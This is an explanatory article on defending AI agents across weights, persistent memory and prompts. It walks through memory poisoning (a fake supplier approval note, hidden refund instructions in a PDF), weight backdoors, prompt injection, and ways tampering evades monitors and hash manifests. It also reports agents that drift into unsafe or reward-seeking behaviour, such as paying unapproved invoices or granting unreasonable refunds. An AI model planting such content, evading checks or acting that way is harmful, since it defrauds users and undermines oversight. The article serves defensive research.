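# Cross-layer defence of AI agents: monitoring weights, memory and prompts together

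## What can be changed in an AI agent, and by whom

An AI agent is a software system that sends text to a language model, carries out the action the model selects, such as running a program or searching the web, and returns the result to the model for the next step. Its behaviour depends on the model, the instructions its operator wrote, the notes it keeps from earlier sessions, the tools it can call and the text it reads while working. Each of these is a layer, a part that someone can change without changing the rest. A coding assistant may behave differently on Tuesday because its developer replaced the model overnight, a colleague edited a configuration file, or the assistant saved a mistaken note on Monday, and these causes can look the same to someone using it.

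A cross-layer defence monitors two or more layers and lets findings in one affect decisions about another. For example, if a monitor flags a web page as suspicious, the defence might also withhold any note the agent saved after reading that page. How much of such a defence anyone can build for a given agent depends on who can write to each layer and who can inspect it.

### One pass of the agent loop

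*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration that govern a model's execution. The paper lists seven functions of the harness, including preparing each model input, dispatching tool calls, preserving information between sessions and enforcing permissions.

A model behind an API (the interface through which outside software calls it) often keeps nothing between calls, so everything the agent is to take into account has to be in the prompt, the full text the model receives at each call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Before that request, the harness inserts general instructions, the list of tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission,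 any instructions the user keeps on file, and the current working directory. In an agent with a memory store, the harness can also search the store and add entries that seem relevant. The model then either answers or requests a tool call, here a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a message for the user. The agent may also save information during this process for later use.

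Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a sentence the agent read in its first tool call is still in the model's input many calls later, unless the harness has replaced the conversation with a shorter version to save space. Codex labels the items by role, and the roles have an order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The label indicates how much weight the model should give the content, but does not enforce it. A command hidden in the README arrives in the same stream as the request to read the README. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), traces many weaknesses of such systems to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions, and compares it to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.

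Damage is limited when an agent forgets everything at the end of a task. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that the safety argument for such an agent covers a single episode: if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised, the agent behaves well. That argument fails once the agent keeps notes, because the agent can retrieve a bad record from last month even when today's prompt is clean.

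### The layers and three attacks on them

The weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, including add-on adapters from later fine-tuning. A bank that trains a general model further on its own letters changes the weights, and the model then writes in the bank's manner with no instruction to do so. (The layers inside a neural network, or network layers, are a separate matter: all of them belong to the weights.)

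Persistent memory is text or records that an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones, such as a coding assistant's note on a project's conventions. Ding and colleagues study a wider class of stored state that also includes open tasks, permissions and credentials, because a record can permit an action as well as inform it. For example, a login that the agent saved in spring may still give it access to an account in autumn, long after the user meant that access to end.

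A prompt has a fixed part and a changing part. The fixed part, or standing instructions, consists of the system prompt and any files on role, rules or identity that the harness loads into every session. A simple example is "You are a financial assistant; be concise." The changing part contains the user's request, retrieved memories and tool outputs.

Three basic attacks correspond roughly to these layers. Prompt injection plants instructions in text the agent reads, so that it obeys someone other than its user or operator. For example, an email might contain a line that makes an email assistant forward private messages to a stranger. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and calls it direct when the user types the overriding instructions. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection.

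Memory poisoning plants false or malicious content in an agent's persistent memory to influence its later behaviour. A shopping agent might read a page that leads it to record a fraudulent seller as one the user trusts, then buy from that seller weeks later. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that the harmful content need not appear in the request that triggers it, and that an attacker can influence memory through ordinary conversation, without database access. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), an article from the software-security organisation OWASP, a researcher describes work at Cisco on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a routine developer workflow could turn into a persistent prompt injection.

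A backdoor is behaviour hidden in the weights, or in another component, that appears only when a trigger is present. A code-writing model might produce sound programs until a certain phrase appears in the request, and then insert a security flaw. Further training does not reliably remove a backdoor. NIST cites research in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned the model for their own purposes, and after additional safety training. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a review of 66 studies, includes backdoors outside the weights, in which attackers embed conditional behaviour in the worked examples that guide an agent's planning.

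### Who can alter each layer, and who can inspect it

The table gives the usual arrangement. Products differ, mainly in how much they let the agent and the user edit.

| Layer | Who can normally alter it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model developer; a deployer with open weights or a fine-tuning service; indirectly, suppliers of training data | Whoever holds the weights, and then mostly by testing behaviour |
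| Prompts: standing instructions | The model's host, the deployer and often the user; the agent, if it may edit its own files | Whoever holds the files |
| Prompts: text read during a task | The user; authors of web pages, emails and documents | Whoever can read the harness's logs |
| Persistent memory | The agent; the user, by talking to it; the deployer who runs the store; indirectly, authors of text the agent reads | The deployer; the user, where the product shows the entries |
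| Tools | The deployer or user who connects them; the operator of an outside tool service | The deployer sees descriptions and outputs; for a remote service, often only the operator sees the code |

NIST sorts attackers by four similar powers. Control of training data or of the model lets an attacker change the weights. Control of resources, meaning documents or pages that the model will take in, lets an attacker change the prompt, as does access to the query box. None of the four is write access to memory, but memory poisoning doesn't require it, because the agent can do the writing if the attacker supplies content that it will save. Someone who writes a web page, with no account with the deployer and no contact with the user, can therefore reach both the prompt and memory.

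Several parties control Codex's standing instructions and tools. The server sets the system message and the order of the opening items. The client, the software on the user's side, supplies the tools and the main instructions, which come either from a file the user names or from the program's default. Codex can also connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, and Bolin notes that such a service can change its list of tools during a conversation. The sandbox that confines Codex's own command tool does not cover these outside tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

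The ability to inspect an agent is more unevenly divided. A deployer who reaches a model through an API cannot see its weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it runs. Any detector that reads activations therefore needs either the host's cooperation or a model with open weights. The Codex client receives only a summary of the model's written reasoning, with an encrypted block attached that the server can decrypt but the client cannot. The host receives the prompts but not the memory store or the files behind them. OpenAI also does not keep the data of customers with a zero-retention agreement, which makes it hard to compare their prompts from one week to the next. With a commercial model, the deployer can monitor memory, prompts and tool calls, and the host can monitor the model, so a defence that covers all of them requires the two to share information.

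If a model's weights are open, the deployer can examine and probe it directly, but anyone else can modify a copy and publish it. NIST warns that attackers can offer maliciously designed models to developers who build on other people's work.

### Comparing the layers on four properties

Someone who holds a layer may be unable to read it. Wei and colleagues observe that people can inspect instructions, memory records and code directly and compare versions, whereas explaining why two versions of a model behave differently can take additional controlled experiments. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) turns this kind of difference into a rough score. It divides an agent into five parts. Three concern weights: the original pretraining, the later training that shapes the model's conduct (post-training alignment), and changes to weights or adapters while the agent is in service. The other two are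 memory and the agent's self-description, a file on its character or role that belongs to the standing instructions.

Each part gets four values between 0 and 1. The rate of change μ says how often it changes, and observability o how easily people can see the change. Reversibility r says how easily they can undo it, and coupling c how strongly it affects the rest of the agent. Tallam combines them into what the paper calls governance load, a measure of how hard the part is to keep under control:

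g = μc(1 − r) / (o + ε)

The constant ε = 0.05 keeps the score finite when observability is close to zero. The score rises with more frequent change and stronger coupling, and falls when changes are easier to reverse and observe.

| Part of the agent | μ | c | r | o | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
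| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights or adapters changed in service | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 / 0.60, or about 0.61. Weights that change in service score 0.20 × 1.00 × 0.90 / 0.20, or 0.90. Self-description changes more often than anything else in the table but scores only 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.02, because anyone with the file can compare it with yesterday's copy and restore the old text.

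Tallam chose these inputs to illustrate the framework and did not measure them. The ranking is sensitive to these choices. If memory's observability were 0.25 instead of 0.55, as it might be for a store with thousands of entries that nobody reads, its score would rise to 1.21 and pass that of the weights. The reversibility of 0.95 for self-description also looks too high, because restoring a file is not the same as restoring the behaviour it shaped, and Tallam's small experiment found a gap between the two. With a reversibility of 0.35, the same as memory's, self-description would score 0.31.

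The formula also measures the burden of continuing change rather than exposure to attack. An agent whose weights stay fixed after deployment has μ = 0 in the last row and scores zero there, even though the weights may have contained a backdoor before the deployer downloaded them. The formula has no term for who can write to a layer, so a memory store open to any web page could receive the same score as one that only an administrator can edit. The general pattern holds despite these objections: most of the difficulty lies outside the text that people can most easily check. Tallam warns that a stable self-description stops being good evidence of a stable agent once reviewers treat it as proof, because behaviour can shift through memory or weights while the file stays the same.

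### Manipulation and drift

Some harmful changes happen without an attacker. Tallam focuses mostly on drift, the accumulation of updates that each look reasonable but together leave the agent in a state nobody authorised. Ding and colleagues give ordinary examples. An agent keeps repeating a procedure that worked once, even where it no longer fits. A summary from months ago outweighs fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. An agent condenses its notes and loses the exact date that a later action needs.

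The word "drift" does not always imply an innocent cause. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses "memory drift" for the effect of poisoned memories, and Baek and colleagues use "drift" for what happens when an agent keeps retrieving compromised information.

A monitor can have trouble telling where a change to an agent's memory came from. For example, an agent may have stored a note that invoices from a certain supplier need no second approval. The user may have said so three times in a hurry, the agent may have generalised from a few invoices that went through without trouble, or the supplier may have planted the idea in a document. In each case the note has the same wording, the harness retrieves it on the same occasions, and the agent makes the same payment.

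Tallam's notation shows why a better classifier does not solve this. The agent has a full state x, covering all its layers, but the people in charge see only a projection of it, y = O(x), which consists of the visible files, logs and behaviour. If an attack and ordinary learning lead to the same x, they produce the same y, so no test on y can tell them apart. Logs help only where they record how the state came about.

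Examining memory entries one at a time does not help much to distinguish an attack from drift. *DriftGuard* cites an attack that combines individually innocuous memory fragments into something harmful, and drift can fairly be described the same way. Provenance, a record of where content came from and what it was derived from, would separate the two cases, but it is easy to lose. When an agent reads a web page and saves a summary in its own words, the record names the agent as the author and omits the page unless the harness noted it at the time.

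It may still be right for a monitor to withhold the supplier note before the cause is known, since this prevents the payment whether the note came from an attack or from drift. The repair, however, depends on the cause. After an attack, someone has to find out how the note got in and look for other entries that came the same way. After drift, the fault is in the rule the agent uses to decide what to keep, so deleting one note doesn't fix it.

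## How manipulation passes from one layer to another

Content moves between an agent's layers by four routes. The agent stores what it reads, the harness puts stored notes back into the prompt, a developer trains the model on records of past work, and the new weights affect how the model responds to every later prompt. A defence confined to one layer can examine the content only while it is in that layer, where it often looks harmless.

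For example, an AI office assistant might handle a company's email and invoices. The company requires a second person to approve any payment above €5,000. On 3 March, a supplier sends a delivery update and falsely adds that the finance department has already approved its invoices for the year. The assistant saves a note that this supplier's invoices are already approved. On 10 April, a clerk asks the assistant to process the week's invoices, including one for €9,000 from the same supplier. The harness retrieves the note, the model treats the approval rule as satisfied, and the assistant pays the invoice.

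Suppose the company runs three separate checks. A prompt filter scans incoming text for planted instructions. A memory check examines entries when the agent writes them and when the harness retrieves them. A weight check compares the model's files with an approved copy and runs behaviour tests.

### Input stored as memory

On 3 March the prompt filter receives a polite business email from the supplier. The email contains a false statement but no command, so a filter trained to recognise commands has little to detect. The memory check receives a short note of the kind the assistant is supposed to keep. The wording doesn't show whether finance approved the invoices, and the entry may name only the assistant as its author. The weight check finds the approved model, because nobody has changed it.

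A cruder attacker would order the agent to remember something, which the filter could detect more easily. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, constructs such a case. A customer sends a help-desk agent a PDF receipt containing microscopic text that tells the agent to approve certain future refunds without verification. The agent summarises the ticket into memory and replies normally. Six weeks later it approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000, and the logs of both sessions look routine.

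The first step of this attack works on commercial models. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted content caused models including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save invented facts about their users, which could still influence later behaviour after the original text was gone.

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, sets out how little the attacker has to do. The attacker adds text once, to one item that the agent reads in one session, and leaves the standing instructions, user requests, memory software and later tool results alone. Let M_{t−1} be the contents of memory after session t − 1, and x_t the next task. The harness then gives session t the context

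c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

where ρ is whatever retrieval method the memory system uses. If the planted text changed M in the first session, it can enter c in the second or the fiftieth, with no further action by the attacker.

### Memory returning as trusted context

By 10 April the supplier's claim is back in the prompt, now in the assistant's wording and from the company's own store. A filter that scans only outside text never checks it. A filter that also scans retrieved notes finds only a line about approval, which contains no instruction. The memory check records an ordinary read of a five-week-old entry. As Chu points out, no single session contains evidence that the claim was both planted and used, so a monitor that starts afresh with each session cannot connect the two events.

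Retrieval can also give the content more authority. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) tested memory poisoning on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Once a malicious note was in memory, it influenced later sessions at least some of the time on both agents and in every class of attack. Hermes was substantially more vulnerable. It copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a claim from an email, which is among the least trusted text an agent reads, ends up beside the operator's instructions. An attacker can also place text there by poisoning an instruction file directly.

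The agent may meanwhile do its task well. In one example from the benchmark *MemHarmBench* (2026), an imported note leads an agent to use a firm called Harbor Clearing as the default recipient in expense summaries. In a later session, the agent writes the summary the user asked for but names Harbor Clearing instead of the correct recipient, Northstar Travel. Anyone who checked only whether the agent had completed the summary would record a success.

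### Stored interactions reused as training data

Suppose the company fine-tunes its assistant every month on records of completed tasks. The April record contains a clerk's request, an invoice, a payment and no complaint, so it looks like a good example. Training on it teaches the model to pay such invoices without looking for a second approval. If someone deletes the note afterwards, the tendency remains, because it is now in the weights.

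The prompt filter and the memory check don't apply here unless the company also runs them on its training records. The weight check detects that the model's files have changed, but any authorised training changes them. Only a behaviour test that happened to include a case with a missing approval could reveal the problem.

Separate experiments support parts of this route. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations preferred by simulated biased users. The models then contradicted their own beliefs more often under pressure, even though nobody had added malicious examples. In another experiment, they mixed deliberately wrong medical answers into clean training data. When only 1% of the mixture was bad, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in one of the four models and 24 in another, so a few bad records in a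 large log could matter.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested models before and after training on data the models had generated. All the models became less safe, even where the data contained nothing explicitly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

These experiments show that ordinary interaction data can damage a model and that small amounts can be enough. None of them started with a poisoned memory, so it remains an inference that a planted note could eventually alter the weights.

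### Altered weights changing how every prompt is read

In June someone finds the false note and deletes it. A different supplier then emails a legitimate invoice for €7,000, and the retrained assistant pays it without a second approval. The prompt filter and the memory check correctly report nothing, since the email and the memory store are clean.

An attacker with direct access to a model's weights can plant a backdoor in them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* that such a backdoor can cancel defences against prompt injection, including training that teaches a model to prioritise its original instructions over instructions planted in the text it reads.

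Altered weights can also weaken the checks on other layers. In many agents the model decides what to save to memory, and some filters are themselves language models. If the company used its retrained assistant to screen new notes about approvals, the fault in the weights could let another false note into memory.

The table follows the example through all its steps.

| Step | What reaches the prompt filter | What reaches the memory check | What the weight check finds |
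|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March: the assistant reads the email | A delivery update with a false claim and no command | Nothing yet | The approved model |
| 3 March: it saves the note | Nothing new | A plausible entry, perhaps with no source | The approved model |
| 10 April: the harness retrieves the note | One line from the company's own store, or nothing | An ordinary read | The approved model |
| 10 April: the assistant pays | Nothing new | No new entry | The approved model |
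| May: the company retrains the model | Nothing, unless it scans training records | Nothing, unless it scans training records | Changed files, as after any training |
| June: another invoice arrives | An honest email | A clean store | A changed habit, if a test covers approvals |

Comparing the March email and the April note with the finance department's own record of approvals reveals the fraud, but none of the three checks makes that comparison.

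### Chu's theorem on single-layer defences

Chu argues mathematically that checks of this kind must fail. The survey divides an agent into seven layers: the foundation model, its reasoning during a task, memory, tool execution, coordination with other agents, the ecosystem of outside packages and servers, and governance, which covers logs and accountability. The foundation model corresponds to the weights.

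Each layer i has its own kind of data, R_i, and Chu assumes that no two layers have any data in common. X_i is the data that a monitor of layer i receives while the agent runs. The theorem uses two definitions.

- A defence d is *pure* for layer i if X_i alone determines whether it raises an alert.
- An attack a is *localised* in layer j if its payload appears only in R_j and the attack leaves the data of every other layer unchanged in distribution. Each possible value of X_i is then exactly as likely during the attack as at any other time.

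For a pure defence on layer i and an attack localised in a different layer j, the theorem states:

Pr[d alerts under a] = Pr[d alerts under no attack]

Chu sketches the proof in an appendix. The alert depends only on X_i, and the attack does not change the distribution of X_i, so the attack can't change how often the alert occurs.

A defence with "zero detection power" can therefore still raise alerts. A prompt filter that flags 2% of harmless emails will also flag 2% of emails during an attack confined to memory. Its true positive rate equals its false positive rate, so an alert gives no information about the attack. Adding more prompt filters doesn't help, because they all read the same unchanged data. Chu concludes that a rational attacker will choose whichever layer has no monitor.

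### How far the theorem reaches

Chu's argument depends almost entirely on the definition of a localised attack. In the main text, Chu requires only that the payload stay within one layer's data, and infers from the separation of the layers that nothing observable changes in the others. This doesn't follow, because two sets of data can have no members in common and still depend on each other, as a memory store and a prompt do when the harness copies text from one to the other. The version in the appendix fixes this by assuming that nothing observable changes in the other layers. This makes the proof valid, but the assumption is close to the conclusion.

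The definition also excludes most attacks that matter. A payment is a tool call, so if the false note causes payments that would not otherwise have happened, the distribution of tool calls has changed and the attack isn't localised. An attack that met the definition from beginning to end could never do harm through a tool. Chu acknowledges that the theorem does not cover effects the agent carries from one layer to another, which make up most of what happens in the office example.

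The theorem does hold for part of the attack. Between 3 March and 10 April, the note sits in the store and, if nobody retrieves it, changes nothing else. During that time, even a perfect prompt filter or weight check could not find it.

A standard inequality from probability theory covers the remaining cases. Let δ_i be the largest difference between the probabilities that any event in X_i has with and without the attack. For any pure defence on layer i,

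|Pr[d alerts under a] − Pr[d alerts under no attack]| ≤ δ_i

If the attack leaves no trace in layer i, δ_i is zero and Chu's result follows, but a single-layer monitor may do well when the trace is large. Suppose 1% of ordinary payments above €5,000 skip the lookup in the approval system, and every payment caused by the false note skips it too. A monitor that reads only tool calls and flags large payments without a lookup will catch this attack every time, with a false positive rate of 1%.

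So a monitor on one layer can catch an attack that began in another. But the alert comes at the last moment and doesn't show where the false belief came from, and the note stays in memory, where it can affect the next invoice. Finding the note requires a link back to memory.

Chu also doesn't sort defences into layers as cleanly as the theorem requires. Chu defines the foundation model layer's data as artefacts of the trained weights, but places a perplexity filter in that layer, which measures how improbable a piece of text is. Such a filter could just as well scan a note retrieved from memory.

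### Where published defences are missing

Chu also counted how 116 research papers from January 2021 to April 2026 are spread over the layers. A second scale sorts attacks by the delay before they do harm: none, up to one session, across sessions through memory, or no fixed limit, as with a backdoor in the weights or slow drift. Combining the seven layers with the four delays gives 28 cells. Some papers belong in more than one cell, so there are 144 assignments in total.

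Seven of the 28 cells have no published defence in the sample. Three of these concern the foundation model, where the only listed defences address attacks that take effect within a single call. Some of this gap exists because Chu files interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computation, under reasoning and governance.

One author coded all the papers alone. Chu does not claim that any cell count is robust beyond plus or minus one, which matters when a cell holds one paper or none. The survey is also inconsistent about its seven empty cells. The text reports documented attacks in three of them, but the table of counts shows papers in six. The counts are good enough to show that research clusters around immediate attacks, but not to rank individual gaps. Chu's finding that no benchmark tested attacks across sessions no longer holds, because *MemHarmBench* and *MemoryDojo*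 both do.

### Following a trigger through an agent's steps

How much of an attack shows up outside the layer where it began is a question for experiment. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, built a framework that records it. At each step t their agent produces a plan p_t, retrieved content m_t and a tool result o_t, and the harness adds all three to the context x_t:

x_{t+1} = x_t ∪ {p_t, m_t, o_t}

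Anything planted in an agent's weights, memory or prompts can influence its next plan, search and tool call. The researchers replace one of these components with an attacked version, leave the other two unchanged, and log every intermediate result. If a retrieved document contains a trigger, the log shows which later plan it affected and which action followed.

They ran seven known attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, use websites and drive. Most put the trigger outside the weights, in retrieved documents, worked examples or web pages. The table gives the average success rate for each component attacked.

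| Model family | Planning | Memory | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 77.97% | 60.28% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 54.82% | 23.07% |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 75.39% | 48.98% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 55.45% | 54.45% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 38.91% | 42.20% |

The figures in the GPT row are averages of final outcomes, although the abstract calls them rates of "trigger persistence", which suggests a count of how often a trigger survived from step to step. The planning figure, for example, is the mean of six success rates, for one attack on two GPT models in three applications. A high value shows that a trigger placed in one component often determined what the agent did in the end, but not how many steps the trigger passed through. The averages also omit the web agent, on which the same memory attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time with one Gemini model and never with the Claude model.

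Memory was the most exposed component in four of the five families. These tests begin at retrieval, with the harmful content already stored, so they cover the office example from 10 April onwards but not the step in which the assistant writes the note.

Agents under attack often kept doing their assigned tasks, so tracking task quality would hardly reveal the attack. In one test, a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B carried out the attacker's goal in 88.34% of triggered cases, while its accuracy on the assigned task fell only from 78.45% to 75.89%. Feng and colleagues also tried a detection method designed for stand-alone models, which looks for unusual probabilities in the words a model produces. The signal was small and inconsistent, and they suggest that ordinary reasoning, retrieved text and tool output dilute it over many steps.

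### The same routes without an attacker

Shao and colleagues studied how agents that learn from experience can become less safe without an attacker. After each task, the agent receives feedback and updates one or more of four parts: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of model calls that the harness runs). The researchers measured safety before and after these updates.

In the memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and distilled strategies from them. It then received requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its context. In the workflow experiment, an optimiser revised a coding agent built on Qwen2.5-72B over 20 rounds, with performance on programming tasks as its only objective. The weights stayed the same in both experiments.

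| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

When the agent's memory was full of coding strategies rather than empty, refusals fell by 45 percentage points and successful harmful outputs rose by 20 points. Many of the requests it no longer refused therefore still did not produce working harmful code. This comparison can't separate the effect of the strategies' advice from the effect of filling the prompt with coding material. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references, refusals recovered to 66.9%, which suggests that relying too heavily on the memories explains part of the fall.

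In another experiment, closer to the office assistant example, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the user or the business. Without the memory, they never did so. In a simulation of 100 customer-service rounds, a Qwen2.5-72B agent behaved steadily until round 60, then deteriorated abruptly. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and learned to link refunds with good ratings. The simulated customer was not an attacker, but a dishonest customer could deliberately teach the agent the same link.

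Liu and colleagues repeated the memory test on 11 newer models. In customer service, ten gave unsafe responses in 90 to 100% of cases with the accumulated memory and in 0 to 10% without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any of the four fields. Each percentage is based on about ten cases. The baseline was also less safe than in the earlier study, since the other ten models already responded unsafely in 40 to 80% of sales cases without any memory.

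The optimised workflow made three independent attempts at each task and then selected one. Shao and colleagues found that the selection step could favour the more detailed answer, which for a harmful request could mean the more dangerous one. A reviewer who examined the weights, the memory and each instruction separately would have found nothing suspicious. Adding a safety instruction to the selection step reduced the attack success rate only from 83.1% to 77.5%.

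## Checking that the model, prompt and tools are the approved ones

The simplest check that covers several layers at once compares an agent's components with a list of those its owners approved. This list, called a manifest, gives a cryptographic hash of each component, such as the model, the system prompt and the tool definitions. Before each run, a program hashes the current components. If any hash differs from the manifest, the program stops the agent or alerts someone, so a changed prompt can block a run even when the model is unchanged.

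### Hashes, signatures and hardware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string. With SHA-256, a common choice, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string. A company can therefore check a model file of many gigabytes by comparing its hash with that of the approved file. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six components. The hash of the system prompt begins c23ca1 in the manifest and f957c9 on the running system, while the other five hashes match, so the operator knows to examine the system prompt.

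On their own, hashes protect only against accidents and against an intruder who can change a component but not the manifest. Someone who can change both will replace the hash too. The company therefore has to trust everyone who can edit the manifest, and the program that computes the hashes.

The person who approves a release can sign the manifest of approved hashes with a private key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can verify the signature. An intruder who edits the manifest cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. The signature can also cover a record of a component's build process and sources. The company still depends on whoever holds the private key and on the machine that compares the hashes, because an intruder who controls that machine can report the approved hashes while running something else.

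Attestation is evidence, often signed by hardware, that the components now running match the approved ones. With hardware attestation, the processor hashes the first piece of software as it loads. That software hashes the next piece before starting it, and the chain continues up to the agent. The processor then signs a report of these hashes with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The person checking sends a fresh random number that must appear in the signed report, so an attacker can't reuse an old report. Even someone with full control of the machine's operating system cannot forge the result. The company has to trust the chip maker, the software at the start of the chain and whoever decided which hashes count as approved.

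### Judging the answers instead

Su and colleagues built a benchmark, DIB-Bench, to find out how much tampering a company would miss if it only tested whether the agent still answers well. Their manifest covered the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the retrieval rules and documents, the software dependencies and the postprocessor, which edits the model's text before anyone receives it. Each tampered version differed from the approved system in one of these. In one version the researchers replaced the model with a different, usually smaller one, and in another they made a restricted tool look safe.

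The approved system and the six tampered versions each answered 120 synthetic tasks, with three pairs of models and three random seeds, for 7,560 answers in all. A set of fixed rules and two language models graded the answers. The table gives the percentage each grader accepted.

| Version | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved system | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Different model | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
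| Altered prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Altered tool definition | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Altered retrieval | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Altered dependency | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Altered postprocessor | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Mean of the six tampered versions | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |

The manifest check rejected every tampered version and passed the approved one every time. This follows from the design, because the tampering always changed a component listed in the manifest.

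Su and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that stronger graders are worse at detecting tampering. GPT-5-nano also accepted more answers from the approved system than the fixed rules did, so part of the rise in accepted answers from tampered systems is general leniency. The gap between the approved system and the tampered average didn't shrink steadily, measuring 9.0 points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning effort. Moreover, accepting a correct answer from a changed system isn't a grading error.

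The study is more convincing on a narrower point, that answer quality is poor evidence of which system produced the answers. GPT-5-nano, asked to look for signs of a system departing from its declared policy, flagged 54.0% of answers from the approved system and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt. Grading worked where the tasks happened to test the changed behaviour. For instance, the rules accepted none of the altered postprocessor's answers on tasks about guarding secrets.

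The inequality for single-layer monitors has a counterpart here, which Su and colleagues prove. If ε is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of answers, averaged over the test inputs, then with N randomly drawn test cases any grader satisfies

|Pr[alarm | tampered] − Pr[alarm | approved]| ≤ Nε

If ε is 0.0001, for example, a thousand test cases can separate the two alarm rates by at most 0.1. If ε is zero, the two rates are equal however many test cases are used.

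To test whether such a system could still do harm, Su and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger appeared in the request. On the ordinary tasks, the altered Qwen2.5-7B agent made the same decisions as the approved one, and every grader accepted it. On 58 requests containing the trigger, it broke policy or leaked a secret 81.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. The manifest caught all of these because the prompt's hash had changed.

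The hash check did not catch the same instruction in the chat template, the file that arranges the separate messages into the text the model receives, because the manifest did not list that file. Every hash matched and the ordinary answers looked normal, but 86.2% of the triggered answers were harmful. Changing the sampling temperature, an unlisted setting that controls how random the model's wording is, also altered a third of the answers without causing a mismatch. Hashing the fully assembled prompt would have caught the instruction in the template, but a company has to think in advance of every part that needs checking.

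### Three designs

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes Know Your Agents, an open-source governance layer that hashes 18 fields of an agent's definition, including the system prompt, the model, the tools, the access level and the required degree of human supervision. It leaves out counters and timestamps, which would change the hash for no useful reason. When the hash differs from the approved one, the software looks up the approved version, lists the fields that changed and sends them to an operator for review. Earlier versions stay in an append-only history, and restoring one creates a new entry. The operator can also sign the hash of an approved definition.

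Quadri lists three changes that the hash cannot reveal: the provider alters the model behind the same name, a tool starts to return different data, or someone changes the documents the agent searches. An agent can also depart from its definition while the definition stays the same. One defined as sharing control with a human might run alone 90% of the time, so KYA separately records how much supervision each run had.

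KYA uses a single secret key both to create and to verify entries in its audit log. The operator holds that key, so a dishonest operator could alter an entry and recompute everything after it. Quadri writes at one point that not even the operator can rewrite the log, but also lists a trusted operator among the assumptions.

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) apply the check between organisations. One of the system's five parts, the attestation plane, compares the model, a pinned tool and a hash of the system prompt with approved values just before the harness calls the model. They tested it in a simulation with five agent models, running most attacks 75 times.

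| Attack | Stopped without the attestation plane | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned tool | 81% | 100% |
| Edited system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, nothing stopped the model swap, because GPT-3.5-Turbo took over and did the work without giving cause for suspicion. The other attacks sometimes failed because the model refused to cooperate. The attestation plane did not help against prompt injection, which leaves all the approved components in place. The system stopped 52% of attempts with or without the plane.

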